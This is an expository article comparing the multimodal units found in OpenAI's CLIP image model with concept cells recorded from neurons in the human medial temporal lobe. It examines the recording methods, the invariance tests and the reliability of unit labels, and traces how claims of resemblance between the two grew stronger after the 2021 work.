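# CLIP's multimodal neurons and concept cells in the human medial temporal lobe

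## Concept cells, CLIP units and the claim that they are alike

Concept cells are neurons in the human brain that respond to one person, place or thing across very different pictures and, in the strict sense of the term, to its name as well. They lie in the medial temporal lobe (MTL), a region deep in the brain that is central to memory, and neuroscientists know of them from recordings in epilepsy patients. CLIP is an image model that OpenAI published in 2021. Some of its units respond to a person or an idea whether it appears as a photograph, a drawing or a written name. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) called these units multimodal neurons and compared them to concept cells. Later writers have repeated the comparison, sometimes in stronger terms.

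### Spikes, patients and the medial temporal lobe

A neuron signals to other neurons with spikes, electrical pulses that last about a millisecond. One cell's spikes are all much the same size, so researchers look at how many it fires and when. They record the spikes with a thin wire placed close to the cell. Several cells are usually within range of the wire, so researchers sort the spikes by shape. They call a set of spikes that they can attribute to one neuron a single unit, and a set from several neurons that they cannot separate a multi-unit.

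Researchers record single neurons in the MTL of epilepsy patients being evaluated for surgery, rather than in healthy volunteers, as Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026) explain in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*. When drugs fail to control a patient's seizures, surgeons may remove the tissue where the seizures start. If scans and scalp recordings do not show where that is, they implant electrodes deep in the brain and wait for seizures, typically for a week or more. The MTL is a common target, and fine wires at the electrode tips can record single neurons there while the patient lies in bed looking at pictures. Doctors choose the sites on medical grounds alone, so researchers cannot choose where to record. Rey, Ison and colleagues (2014), in *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, present the method as a way to narrow the gap between animal experiments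 and brain scans. Scans would miss concept cells because they measure the combined activity of many neurons, and neighbouring MTL neurons tend to respond to unrelated things.

The MTL comprises the hippocampus, the amygdala, the entorhinal cortex and the parahippocampal region. The most famous evidence about its function comes from H.M., a patient whose surgeons removed much of it on both sides to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards he could not form new memories, but his scores on perceptual tasks stayed close to those of controls. People can lose much of the MTL and still make sense of what they see, which matters for the comparison with CLIP because CLIP is a system for recognising pictures.

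*Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005), published in *Nature*, made the cells famous. The team showed eight patients pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects. In one patient, a single unit in the hippocampus fired for all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own. It averaged 4.85 spikes between 300 and 600 milliseconds after one of these pictures appeared, compared with 0.02 spikes over 700 milliseconds beforehand. In another patient, a unit fired for the actress Halle Berry, including a drawing of her and the letters of her name. Only eight of the 132 units that responded to any picture responded to names. The team used "invariance" to mean that different pictures of one subject activate a unit "mainly, albeit not necessarily uniquely".

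In a 1969 lecture, the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin told a mocking story about a surgeon who deletes the brain cell that codes for a patient's mother. Since then, a "grandmother cell" has meant a single neuron that alone stands for one person, and few neuroscientists have wanted to be seen as believing in such cells. Quian Quiroga and colleagues wrote that they did not mean to imply neurons of this kind, partly because some of their units responded to more than one individual. According to Quanta Magazine's *Concept Cells Help Your Brain Abstract Information and Build Memories* (2025), people called them "Jennifer Aniston cells" anyway, and "concept cells" caught on only in 2012, when Quian Quiroga used it in the title of a review. The usual definition has since expanded to include responses to sound. Niediek and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human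 concept neurons during sleep*, define concept cells by their response to different pictures of a person or object and to its written and spoken name.

### CLIP and its units

CLIP consists of two networks trained together, an image encoder and a text encoder (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the text encoder turns a caption into a list of the same length. Training used a contrastive objective, meaning that it adjusted both encoders to bring each picture's list close to the list for its own caption and move it away from the lists for other captions. The training set held 400 million pictures from the internet, labelled only by the text that accompanied them there.

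After training, the model can sort pictures into categories that nobody specified in advance. The user writes a short description of each category, runs the descriptions through the text encoder, and picks the one whose encoding is closest to the picture's.

The image encoder computes many layers of intermediate numbers between the picture and the final list. Goh and colleagues found multimodal neurons in every size of CLIP they examined but concentrated on a mid-sized version called RN50x4, whose image encoder is a convolutional network. Each layer of this network consists of channels. A channel applies the same calculation at every position in the picture, and its output is high wherever the input matches a pattern learned in training. A CLIP unit is one of these channels. Its activation is its output, which researchers can reduce to a single number for the whole picture.

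Activations and spike counts are different measures, though they are easily confused because writers on neural networks also talk of neurons "firing". The scale of an activation is arbitrary, so Goh and colleagues expressed activations in standard deviations from zero. An activation can also be negative, at least before the step in the network that replaces negative numbers with zero. Rainbow flags and photographs of Martin Luther King Jr, for instance, drove a unit for Donald Trump well below zero. A spike count can't be negative, so if a neuron is as quiet as the Aniston one, its count can barely fall when a picture suppresses it. A given picture produces the same activation in CLIP every time, whereas a neuron's spike count varies from one showing to the next, which is why experimenters repeat each picture.

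CLIP has a text encoder, but Goh and colleagues studied only the image encoder. When they report that a unit responds to the word "spider", they mean that it responds to an image of the written word. The 2005 human test was similar in this respect, because patients also saw names as letters on a screen. Goh and colleagues did consider the text encoder as a second kind of multimodality, perhaps comparable to a human neuron that responds to a spoken name. They set it aside because CLIP was trained to match pictures with captions, so finding such a match would be no surprise.

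### What Goh and colleagues claimed

The comparison with the brain came after the project had started. According to the credits of the article, which appeared in the online journal *Distill* on 4 March 2021, Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh discovered the Spider-Man unit while looking at pictures that activated CLIP's units. Nick Cammarata then drew the connection to neurons in the brain, and that connection became the frame for the whole article.

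The central comparison has three columns. One shows the Halle Berry neuron. The next shows CLIP's Spider-Man unit, which responds to photographs of people in the costume, to comics and drawings, to the written word "spider", and to actual spiders. The last shows a face detector from Inception v1, an older image classifier, which responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text. The contrast with the face detector is good evidence that CLIP has something earlier vision models lacked, or at least something nobody had found in them. The evidence for this is better than the evidence that CLIP resembles the brain, which is a separate claim.

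The other pairings are looser. Goh and colleagues suggested that the Trump unit might be seen as similar to a Bill Clinton neuron from the 2005 paper. The two may well be alike, but there is very little evidence about the human neuron. Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported in one sentence, as an unpublished observation from earlier recordings, that it responded only to three completely different images of Clinton. They did not mention a drawing or his written name. For the Trump unit, the CLIP team labelled about 650 images by hand.

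They found no exact counterpart for Jennifer Aniston, but offered a unit for *Friends*, the television series in which she starred, that fires for her. They also matched a *Star Wars* unit with a *Star Wars* neuron from a later human study. The *Friends* pairing looks weaker given that Arruda and Quian Quiroga describe a neuron that responded to Aniston and her co-star Lisa Kudrow but not to other cast members. Arruda and Quian Quiroga take this as a sign that the neuron was not coding the category "*Friends* cast", which would make it different from a unit for the show as a whole.

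The article called some of the CLIP units "strikingly similar" to cells studied in neuroscience, meaning that, like the human cells, they respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and images of its name. This claim covers which inputs produce a response, but not how the response arises or what it is for. The article also noted that CLIP has no dedicated unit for the vast majority of people it recognises and represents them with combinations of units instead.

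"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" rejects the term "grandmother neuron" because CLIP's units also respond, more weakly, to associated things. For example, a Barack Obama unit fires for Michelle Obama, and a unit for morning fires for pictures of breakfast. The paper also warns that "concept neurons", a term some neuroscientists use for the human cells, could lead people to read too much into the artificial ones. It suggests thinking of a unit as something like the visual version of a topic feature.

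The idea of a topic feature comes from language models. A word embedding is a list of numbers for a word, computed so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists, and a topic feature is a component that has a high value for everything belonging to one topic. If the Trump unit stands for the concept of Donald Trump, its response to Mike Pence needs explaining, whereas a topic feature would be expected to respond to Pence, only less strongly. "Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" describes such units as landscapes of associations with the person as the tallest peak. But association does not by itself separate CLIP from the brain, since human concept cells also respond to associated people, as the Kudrow case shows.

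Goh and colleagues open their article with a remark that Quian Quiroga made to *New Scientist*, about a transformation from visual shapes to "conceptual information". His actual words were "conceptual memory-related information". They give the full remark in a note and explain that they dropped the part about memory as less relevant, which is reasonable for an article about a vision model. But memory was his point, and he went on to say that these cells plug what a person sees into "the rich tapestry of memory". Arruda and Quian Quiroga still argue that the cells are building blocks of memory for events. Without the part about memory, concept cells look like the last stage of seeing, which makes them sound much more like CLIP.

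### How the claim grew

OpenAI went further in the blog post announcing the work. It described a "remarkable resemblance" between the Spider-Man unit and the Halle Berry neuron, and presented the discovery as a clue to what may be a common mechanism of synthetic and natural vision, namely abstraction. Although hedged, this is a claim about mechanism, and the *Distill* article contains no brain recordings that could test it. OpenAI also described the human cells as responding to clusters of abstract concepts around a common theme. That description fits the Spider-Man unit but is a poor account of the 2005 findings, which were mostly about single individuals and landmarks, so it makes the human cells sound more like the CLIP unit.

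The comparison was worded even more strongly in the press. In Axios' *Seeing like an AI* (2021), Goh said that the brain and systems like CLIP seem to be converging on a very similar way of organising information. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said there that the similarity was a good sign for deep learning's prospects. In *Researchers are peering inside computer brains. What they’ve found will surprise you*, Kahn (2021) wrote in *Fortune* that the Halle Berry neuron had fired when the patient heard Berry's name, but the patient had read it. Kahn also presented the 2005 paper as evidence that the brain may have "grandmother" neurons, an interpretation that Quian Quiroga and colleagues had explicitly rejected.

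Scientists also dropped some of the caution. By the end of 2021, Choksi and colleagues had written in *Multimodal Neural Networks Better Explain Multivoxel Patterns in the Hippocampus* that researchers had discovered "similar concept cells" in CLIP, which is close to the term Goh and colleagues had tried to avoid. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) treats the parallel with human neurons as a reason CLIP is especially interesting to study. Neither is a wild overstatement, but scientists increasingly take the likeness as a premise instead of presenting it as a finding.

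### What would settle it

Researchers picked the Berry neuron and the Spider-Man unit from a large number of candidates, and a long enough search can turn up look-alikes in almost anything. Judging the likeness therefore requires knowing whether the units found this way respond to photographs, drawings and names, how many respond to all three, and how much else activates them. A unit that responds to every picture of Spider-Man but also to a tenth of all other pictures is not very selective for Spider-Man.

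A unit that passes the test might still be responding to who is in the picture, to things associated with that person, or only to the person's appearance. These can be hard to tell apart when the stimuli are celebrities. The unit might also carry the concept by itself or be one visible part of a pattern spread over many units. CLIP needed a vast collection of captioned pictures to acquire its responses, and it is unclear whether people acquire theirs in a similar way. It is also unclear whether the responses serve similar purposes, since CLIP matches images with captions while the medial temporal lobe supports memory. The most direct test would be to show a model and a person the same pictures and compare their responses, which neither the 2005 paper nor the 2021 article did.

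## Finding candidate units in patients and in CLIP

Researchers found both the Jennifer Aniston neuron and CLIP's Spider-Man unit by searching, but they had much less access to the units in patients than in CLIP. In patients, they could record a few dozen units at a time and had about half an hour to find pictures that activated them. At OpenAI, researchers could measure every unit's activation exactly and show it millions of pictures, so the hard part was choosing which units to look at and working out what they responded to.

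### Electrodes and spike sorting

The microwires that record single neurons run through the hollow core of the clinical electrode and stick out of its tip. Rey and colleagues describe wires 40 micrometres wide that protrude by 3 to 5 millimetres. In the 2005 experiment, each electrode carried nine wires, eight for recording and one for reference.

Researchers can't move the wires to look for a better cell. Quian Quiroga (2019), in *Plugging in to Human Memory*, writes that a difference of millimetres in placement can determine whether the team records any single neurons. He also sees an advantage in fixed wires, because experimenters who can move an electrode tend to home in on neurons that fire a lot and can miss those that hardly fire, including many concept cells.

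To separate the neurons recorded on each wire, the 2005 team's software marked a spike wherever the voltage crossed a threshold, reduced the shape of each spike to a few numbers, and grouped spikes with similar shapes. The researchers inspected the groups and sometimes adjusted them by hand. To decide whether a group was a single unit, they looked at how consistent the shapes were, how far the spikes stood out from the noise, and the time between spikes. A neuron needs time to recover after firing, so they expected fewer than 1% of a single neuron's spikes to come within 3 milliseconds of the previous one.

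The wire that recorded the Aniston neuron also recorded a second neuron, which responded to the basketball player Kobe Bryant and to some other pictures. In *Invariance of Single Cells in Human MTL*, the supplement to the 2005 paper, Quian Quiroga and colleagues point out that without good spike sorting they would have seen one multi-unit responding to both Aniston and Bryant. The wire that recorded the Halle Berry neuron also picked up a neuron that responded most strongly to Mother Teresa.

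A merged Aniston and Bryant unit would look polysemantic, meaning it would respond to two or more subjects with no evident connection. An apparently polysemantic unit in a patient may therefore be two neurons that the software failed to separate. CLIP's units are separate by construction and need no sorting, so when one responds to two unrelated things, the mixed response comes from the model itself.

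Poor sorting can also hide a response completely. Rey and colleagues describe a wire that picked up 17,439 spikes in 16 minutes. About 1% came from a neuron that responded to the Taj Mahal, and the response was invisible in the unsorted spikes. The laboratory's older equipment also missed neurons, because researchers set the detection threshold at the start of a session and neurons that were silent then usually went undetected. Better sorting, and an increase from 16 to 64 recording channels, may largely explain why the team found these cells when it did.

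### Screening and testing

The 2005 search had two stages. In the first, a screening session usually held early in the morning, each patient saw a set of pictures, 93.9 on average. The team had chosen some of them after interviewing the patient about their interests. Each picture appeared six times, for one second each time, in shuffled order. To keep patients attentive, the researchers asked them to press a key to indicate whether the picture contained a human face.

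The team quickly analysed the recordings from the morning session and picked out every picture that had driven at least one unit. If too few pictures had done so, it used the ones that had come closest. In a later testing session, it showed three to eight different views of each chosen subject, plus single pictures of other things, for an average of 88.6 pictures. The team tried to run the second session soon after the first, because recording conditions can change within hours and the electrodes may no longer pick up the same neuron.

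The researchers counted a unit's spikes from 300 to 1,000 milliseconds after a picture appeared and took the median over the six showings. A median counted as a response if it was at least two and more than five standard deviations above the unit's average count before pictures appeared. The minimum of two matters for cells that rarely fire. The Aniston neuron's five-standard-deviation threshold, for example, was 0.82 spikes, so without the minimum a median of one spike would have passed.

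The rule had to be strict because 993 units and almost 90 pictures per session gave about 88,000 pairings of a unit with a picture. A false alarm rate of one in a hundred would have produced some 880 spurious responses. Rey and colleagues later lowered the threshold to four standard deviations, but they also required the firing rate to stay high for at least 100 milliseconds and the increase to be consistent across showings of the picture.

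These are the counts from the 21 testing sessions with eight patients:

| | All units | Single units | Multi-units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 993 | 343 | 650 |
| Responded to at least one picture | 132 | 64 | 68 |
| Passed the test for invariance | 51 | 30 | 21 |

About 5% of all units, and 9% of the single units, passed the final test of whether a unit responded more strongly to pictures of one subject than to randomly chosen sets of pictures. Eight of the 51 units that passed responded to two subjects. Six of those eight were multi-units, as expected if some of the double responses came from two neurons recorded on one wire.

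The percentages do not measure how common such cells are in the medial temporal lobe, because most of the subjects pictured in the testing sessions were chosen after a unit had responded to them that morning. The total also counts units separately in each session, so a neuron recorded in two sessions may be counted twice.

### Searching CLIP

The simplest way to find out what a CLIP unit responds to is to run a large collection of images through the encoder and sort them by the unit's activation. Goh and colleagues credit Michael Petrov with making this work at scale. Researchers don't have to guess what the unit might respond to, but they can only find things that are in the collection.

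Feature visualization produces a synthetic picture of what a unit responds to, without needing a collection of images. A program changes an image's pixels step by step to make the unit's activation as high as possible. This is harder for units like the Spider-Man one, because a face, a logo and a word may all activate them. The program tends to draw either all of these at once, which produces nonsense, or only one.

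Goh and his co-authors worked around this by steering the program towards a theme. For faces, they trained a simple classifier to tell faces from ordinary pictures, and used it to favour changes that made the image more face-like. With other themes they could get a text or logo version for the same unit. A steered picture of a face shows which face-like image excites the unit most, but not that the unit prefers faces to other things. The team also struggled to get feature visualization to work on the largest CLIP models, for reasons it could not explain.

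To find units that respond to writing, the researchers rendered dictionary words as images and recorded which words activated each unit most. This takes little enough computation to do for a whole layer. In RN50x4, the top five words were all geographic for 64 units, or 2.5% of the layer, which implies that the layer has about 2,560 units.

The team could also start from a caption and look for units. CLIP compares a picture with a caption in a final multiplication. If $x$ is the list of unit activations for the picture and $t$ is the encoding of the caption, the strength of the match is roughly proportional to $x^{T}Wt$, where $W$ is a fixed table of numbers. For a given caption, $Wt$ contains one weight for each unit, and the units with the largest weights contribute most to a match. The team did this for phrases such as "I feel jealous". The formula ignores where things are in the picture,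 so they checked it by artificially raising the activation of each emotion's top unit on a blank image and confirming that the match with the emotion word improved.

### The sample of 50 units

All four methods can find striking units, but none of them shows how typical those units are. To estimate that, Goh and colleagues examined a sample of 50 units from the last convolutional layer. They classified 38 of them (76%, with a 95% confidence interval of 64 to 88%) as interpretable. Another nine (18%) were polysemantic, responding to separate things that each made sense, and the team could not interpret the remaining three (6%).

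The researchers judged the units themselves, and the note that reports the sample mentions no outside raters or written rule for what counts as interpretable. The confidence interval accounts for the sampling error from picking 50 units out of thousands, but not for any tendency of the researchers to see patterns too readily.

The 76% for CLIP and the 5% of units that passed the invariance test in patients measure different things, so we can't conclude from them that CLIP has far more of these units than the brain does. A CLIP unit that responds to dogs, the colour yellow or watermarks is interpretable even if it doesn't respond to any subject across photographs, drawings and writing. Goh and colleagues did not report how many of the 50 units would pass that test. The 2005 team did not assess what share of its units a person could interpret, which would have been hard with fewer than 100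 pictures, most of which had no effect on a given unit.

### What each search favours

Most hospitals that do these recordings implant only a few patients a year, and Quian Quiroga notes that collecting enough neurons for reliable statistics can take several years. The wards are noisy, and a seizure can shift the wires. He thinks epilepsy itself is unlikely to produce the responses. Neurons in the hemisphere where the seizures don't start respond similarly, and epilepsy should make neurons more excitable, whereas concept cells are unusually selective.

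I think the choice of pictures is the bigger problem.

Researchers show patients familiar things that matter to them, because neurons in the medial temporal lobe respond to these more often. A patient interested in mathematics had a neuron that responded to equations, and a fan of the film *Rocky III* had one that responded to Mr. T, who acted in it. This makes the search efficient but biases the results. Of the 51 invariant units reported in 2005, 38 responded to individual people, six to landmarks, five to animals and two to food, partly because of what the team chose to show.

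Quian Quiroga and colleagues found many responsive neurons in half-hour sessions with 100 pictures. They would rarely have succeeded if each neuron responded to only one of the many thousands of things a person knows, so they concluded that each cell probably responds to more things than the session revealed.

In CLIP, only computing time and patience limit the search, and the bias enters when researchers choose what to present. Goh and colleagues picked the units in their overview and sorted them into families by hand, and they chose the kind of visualization that best illustrated each one. They also searched for the captions that best matched certain emotion units, and they label the printed ones as cherry-picked from a set of 28. They disclose these choices, which are reasonable for introducing a new kind of unit. The overview therefore shows that such units exist in CLIP but not how common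 they are.

### Beyond the top images

Even for a single unit, the images that activate it most can be misleading about what it responds to. Very strong activations are rare, and the many images that activate the unit weakly or moderately may have little in common with the top images.

For example, one of CLIP's units for Africa responds most strongly to the word "Ghana", and its top images are mostly flags, country names and other national symbols. At medium activations, which are far more common, it seems to respond mainly to the ethnicity of the people in the picture. Anyone who looked only at the top images would call it a geography unit and miss what it does most of the time.

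Goh and colleagues discovered this by labelling images from the unit's whole range of activations. They divided the range into equal steps and went through images until they had a fixed number for each step, which took millions of images at the extremes. Nick Cammarata then sorted the images into categories without knowing how strongly each had activated the unit. A labeller who knows that an image scored highly will be inclined to find the expected subject in it. Blinding reduces this bias but doesn't remove it, because the labeller still chose the categories with a hypothesis about the unit in mind.

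The resulting plots show what share of the images at a given activation belong to a category, but not what share of the category's images activate the unit. If half of all pictures of Ghana left the unit near zero, the plot would not make this visible, because far more unrelated images also have activations near zero. To find such misses, researchers have to collect pictures of a subject first and then measure the activations, as the team did with photographs of politicians for the Trump unit.

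Cammarata labelled more than 1,500 images, but only for three case studies: the Trump unit, a unit for mental illness and the African unit. These did not include the Spider-Man unit, which the article compares to the Halle Berry neuron. The human evidence is more complete in this respect, because the 2005 paper plots the Aniston neuron's response to all 87 pictures the patient saw, including those that did not activate it.

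### How reliable are the pictures and labels?

Later work suggests caution in judging units by eye. In a common test, people see images that activate a unit strongly and images that barely activate it, then pick which of two new images belongs with the strong ones. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strong images with ones from the middle of the activation range, which carry almost no information about the unit. Chance was 50%, but people scored 60.0% on one model and 53.6% on another, presumably because they could rule out the wrong answer from the weak images alone. High scores on this test therefore overstate how well people understand a unit.

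Colin and colleagues also asked people to describe in writing what parts of six vision models responded to. People were most confident in their descriptions for DINOv2, yet that model ranked last for agreement between describers. CLIP scored 0.440 on agreement, below the 0.519 of a conventional image classifier of the same size. These results concern a newer CLIP design than RN50x4, and features that a second network had extracted from combinations of units, so they don't directly test the 76% figure. They do suggest that a team's confidence in its own labels is weak evidence that the labels are right.

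*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that earlier studies found real images from a dataset helped people understand convolutional networks more than synthetic feature visualizations did. It still recommends also using feature visualizations to guard against confirmation bias, because a set of photographs can make a unit seem to respond to whatever the photographs happen to share.

Researchers have also built programs that label units automatically. To test such labels, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, gave them to an image generator and measured how often the generated pictures activated the unit more strongly than 99% of real images did. On a standard image classifier, 45 to 58% of the pictures generated from earlier methods' labels passed this test, compared with the 1% expected of random images. The new method reached 86%, partly because it discards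 labels that do badly on the same test.

In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) used a harder test, which was whether a label predicts a unit's activation across all images. They paid people to mark which images contained the labelled subject. Across 200 randomly chosen units in two image classifiers, the average correlation for five labelling methods was only 0.12 to 0.19. The raters were wrong about 13% of the time, which probably lowered these correlations. Oikarinen and colleagues also attribute part of the problem to methods that use only the images that activate a unit most strongly and produce labels too specific to cover weaker activations.

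The same pattern appears in language models. When Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) tested only the strongest activations in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, units seemed about as specific to one concept as specially trained features, but they seemed noticeably less specific when the sample covered the whole range of activations. A label may also depend on the images used to find it. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the first mathematical analysis of when a label would stay the same if the dataset changed.

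In *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025), the work closest to Goh and colleagues' own, Bu and Gandelsman studied the last convolutional layer of RN50x16, a larger relative of RN50x4. They asked whether each unit contributes one fixed thing to CLIP's final description of a picture. When they forced every unit to do so, accuracy on a standard classification test fell from 70.7% to 66.9%. The drop is modest, so a single meaning captures much, but not all, of what the units contribute.

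Labels for individual units could still be badly wrong. One unit contributed most to images of network routers, but an automatic method assigned it words that included "kobe" and "redmond". Bu and Gandelsman got the more sensible label "routers" only after they separated the unit's contribution into the paths by which it reaches the output.

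## Testing responses across photographs, drawings and names

A unit that responds to one picture of Jennifer Aniston may be responding to her, to long blonde hair or to something in the background. Quian Quiroga and colleagues therefore showed each patient several very different pictures of the same subject and measured how consistently a unit responded more strongly to them than to everything else. Nobody appears to have published the same test for a CLIP unit, although it would be easy to run.

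### The 2005 invariance test

The researchers scored each picture by the unit's median number of spikes over six showings. They then set a threshold and counted every picture that scored above it as a response. The hit rate is the share of pictures of the subject that count as responses, and the false positive rate is the share of all other pictures that do. When the threshold is very high, both rates are zero. As the threshold falls, more pictures pass it, until both rates reach one.

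A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. If a unit responds no differently to pictures of the subject than to other pictures, the two rates rise together, so the curve runs along the diagonal and the area under it is about 0.5. If every picture of the subject produces a stronger response than any picture without the subject, the hit rate reaches 1 before the first false positive, and the area is 1.

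The area also has a simpler meaning. Pair each picture of the subject with each of the other pictures. The area is the share of pairs in which the subject's picture scored higher, with a tie counting as half:

$$A = \frac{W + \tfrac{1}{2}T}{n\,m}$$

Here $n$ is the number of pictures of the subject, $m$ is the number of other pictures, $W$ is the number of pairs in which the subject's picture drew the larger response, and $T$ is the number of ties.

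The patient with the Aniston unit saw seven photographs of Jennifer Aniston alone and 80 other pictures, which makes 560 pairs of an Aniston photograph with another picture. The area under the ROC curve was 1.00, so the Aniston photograph produced more spikes in every pair.

To check that this wasn't luck, the researchers drew 99 random sets of seven pictures and calculated an area for each set as if they all showed one person. These surrogate areas were near 0.5, and none was as large as the area for Aniston. A unit passed the test if its real area was larger than all 99 surrogate areas, which corresponds to a probability below 0.01.

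The score depends on which pictures count as pictures of the subject. The 80 other pictures included photographs of Aniston with the actor Brad Pitt, to which the unit did not respond. Counting these as pictures of Aniston would have brought the score below 1.

A unit can also pass without responding to every picture of its subject. Suppose a unit responds to four of the seven pictures of one person and to no other pictures. Its response to the person is stronger in 4 × 80 = 320 of the pairs and tied in the other 240, so its area is 440/560, or 0.79. The 51 units that passed had areas from 0.76 to 1.00, with a median of 0.94, so the lowest-scoring units may have responded to only about half of their subject's pictures. A unit that responded to just one of the seven would have an area of 0.57. It would almost certainly fail, because about one random set in 12 would include that picture and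 have the same area.

The result does not depend much on the choice of statistics. When the researchers used individual showings instead of medians, 55 units passed. When they used an analysis of variance, which tests whether a unit's firing depends on who or what is in the picture, 49 passed. But a unit that responds to many different people can pass an analysis of variance, so the ROC test is more informative.

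### Halle Berry and the Sydney Opera House

The Aniston unit could in principle be responding to how the actress looks, since all seven photographs show her face. The Halle Berry unit is harder to explain this way because it responded to photographs of Berry, a drawing of her, her written name and pictures of her dressed as Catwoman. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.99.

The controls are more informative than the area. The unit did not respond to other drawings, pictures of Catwoman that didn't show Berry, or other names, so pencil lines, the costume and printed letters can't explain its responses. According to Scientific American, it fired for Berry in the Catwoman mask if the patient knew who was wearing it. The 2005 paper shows the unit's response to Berry as Catwoman but mentions the pictures of other Catwomen in only one sentence, without the data.

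A multi-unit in the hippocampus responded to photographs of both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple. The patient had identified both buildings as the Sydney Opera House, so the researchers treated them as one landmark, which gave an area under the ROC curve of 0.97. The multi-unit also responded to the words "Sydney Opera" but not to "Eiffel Tower".

This suggests that the response followed what the patient believed the building to be. The timing of concept cells fits that reading. According to an interview published by the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, a neuroscience institute in London, the cells typically respond after around 400 milliseconds, much longer than people need to recognise an object, and only once a person is aware of what they are seeing.

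However, the patient's mistake also suggests that the two buildings look alike, so their shape could explain the response to the photographs, though not the response to the name. But this was a multi-unit, so one neuron may have responded to the buildings and another to the words. The Berry unit is better evidence because its spikes came from a single neuron.

### How often do names work?

The eight units that responded to both a subject and its name made up 6% of the 132 responsive units. Six were in the hippocampus, one in the amygdala and one in the entorhinal cortex. The percentage is probably a little low, because the 132 units come from all 21 sessions and the researchers showed names in only 18. Even so, at most eight of the 51 units that passed the invariance test meet the strict definition of a concept cell, which requires a response to the name.

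Roy (2013), in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, argues that the brain uses grandmother cells, and quotes Quian Quiroga's 2012 review as saying that "a large proportion of MTL neurons" responded to both pictures and written names. That is hard to reconcile with the 6% figure, though later studies have found higher rates. In the 2026 study of concept neurons during sleep, for example, 86 of 314 selective units also responded to the written name.

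*Explicit Encoding of Multimodal Percepts by Single Neurons in the Human Brain* (2009), by Quian Quiroga and three co-authors, added spoken names. According to National Geographic's *Your brain on Oprah and Saddam*, the team recorded more than 750 neurons in seven patients and represented each subject with three pictures, a printed name and a spoken name. In teaching slides about the paper, Cohanpour and Hopkins (2013) report that 79 units responded to at least one stimulus.

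One of these neurons, in the hippocampus, fired for three pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey, her written name, and her name spoken by a synthesized voice. It also fired, less strongly, for the actress Whoopi Goldberg. Another, in the entorhinal cortex, responded to pictures of Saddam Hussein and to his written and spoken name, and to nothing else in the session. The team found that such invariance increased along the hierarchy of MTL regions. In the slides, the hippocampus has the largest share of units that responded to all three kinds of stimulus.

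Quian Quiroga told ABC News at the time, "What matters for the human is the concept, not how you trigger the concept." Taken literally, this would mean a neuron responds the same way to a face and a name. The ROC test can't show whether this is true, because it only compares the subject's pictures with other pictures. A unit that fired 20 spikes for each photograph of Berry and five for her name would still get a perfect area under the curve if every other picture produced fewer than five.

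Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020), in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, tested whether the responses really are the same. They presented three pictures, a written name and a spoken name for each person, and repeated each stimulus 30 times instead of six. Of 450 units in six patients, 35 responded, to a total of 47 identities. (An identity counts more than once if it activated more than one unit.)

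For 36 of the 47 identities, or 77%, the unit responded more strongly to the three pictures of that person than to pictures of others. The written name produced a response for 38% of identities and the spoken name for 45%. The unit passed all three tests for 28% of identities, more often in the hippocampus than in the amygdala. These are percentages of identities rather than units, so they aren't directly comparable with the 6% from 2005.

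Different pictures of a person produced very similar responses. When two pictures both activated a unit, the strength of the response differed significantly in 20% of pairs and its timing in 8%. Significant differences were more common when a unit responded to both a picture and the written name (35% for strength and 44% for timing) or to both a picture and the spoken name (37% and 55%). The researchers also trained a program to use a unit's spikes to identify which picture of a person the patient was seeing, and it did better than chance for only seven of the 35 units.

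These neurons mostly respond similarly to different pictures of the same person, but often respond differently to the person's picture and name. Rey and colleagues suggest that signals for names reach the MTL from very different parts of the cortex than signals for pictures do.

### A banana by smell, sight and word

A neuron that responds to both written and spoken names might be responding to the word, since both are language. Smell provides a different test. In *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain*, Kehl, Mackay and colleagues (2024) had 17 patients smell 15 odours and identify each from four written options. In most sessions, the patients also looked at pictures of the matching objects.

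A neuron in the amygdala responded to the smell of banana, a picture of a banana and the written word. Kehl and colleagues measured its response to the word only when "banana" was a wrong answer, so the smell of banana could not have caused that response. The neuron was less selective for smells than for pictures, and also fired for the smell of orange and, more weakly, anise. A similar neuron for liquorice was in the piriform cortex, the brain's main area for smell, which the researchers treat as separate from the MTL. It also responded to several other odours, most strongly to anise, a common ingredient of liquorice sweets.

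These are two examples, and the paper gives no count of neurons that responded to a smell, its picture and its word. It reports that, of 1,856 units tested with both smells and pictures, 321 distinguished between smells, 185 distinguished between pictures and 66 did both. If the two abilities were unrelated, about 32 units would have had both. But a unit with both could respond most to the smell of banana and the picture of a fish, so the overlap alone doesn't show that the neurons code concepts.

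In a more convincing test, Kehl and colleagues trained a program to identify smells from the firing of amygdala neurons, then tested it on the neurons' responses to pictures. The program did better than chance, as did one trained on pictures and tested on smells. This implies that smells and pictures of the same thing produce partly similar patterns across many neurons.

### Unit 244 and three meanings of "multimodal"

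CLIP's Spider-Man unit is number 244 in the penultimate layer of RN50x4. Like the Berry unit, it responds to photographs, drawings and writing. Goh and colleagues found that it also responds to Peter Parker, the character's secret identity, and to heroes and villains from the films and comics.

But the two units differ in what they respond to within those formats. The Berry unit responded to the actress and her full name. Unit 244 also responds to real spiders, and the word that Goh and colleagues compare with Berry's name is "spider", which names the animal rather than Spider-Man. A comparable Halle Berry neuron would also fire for pictures of berries and the word "berry".

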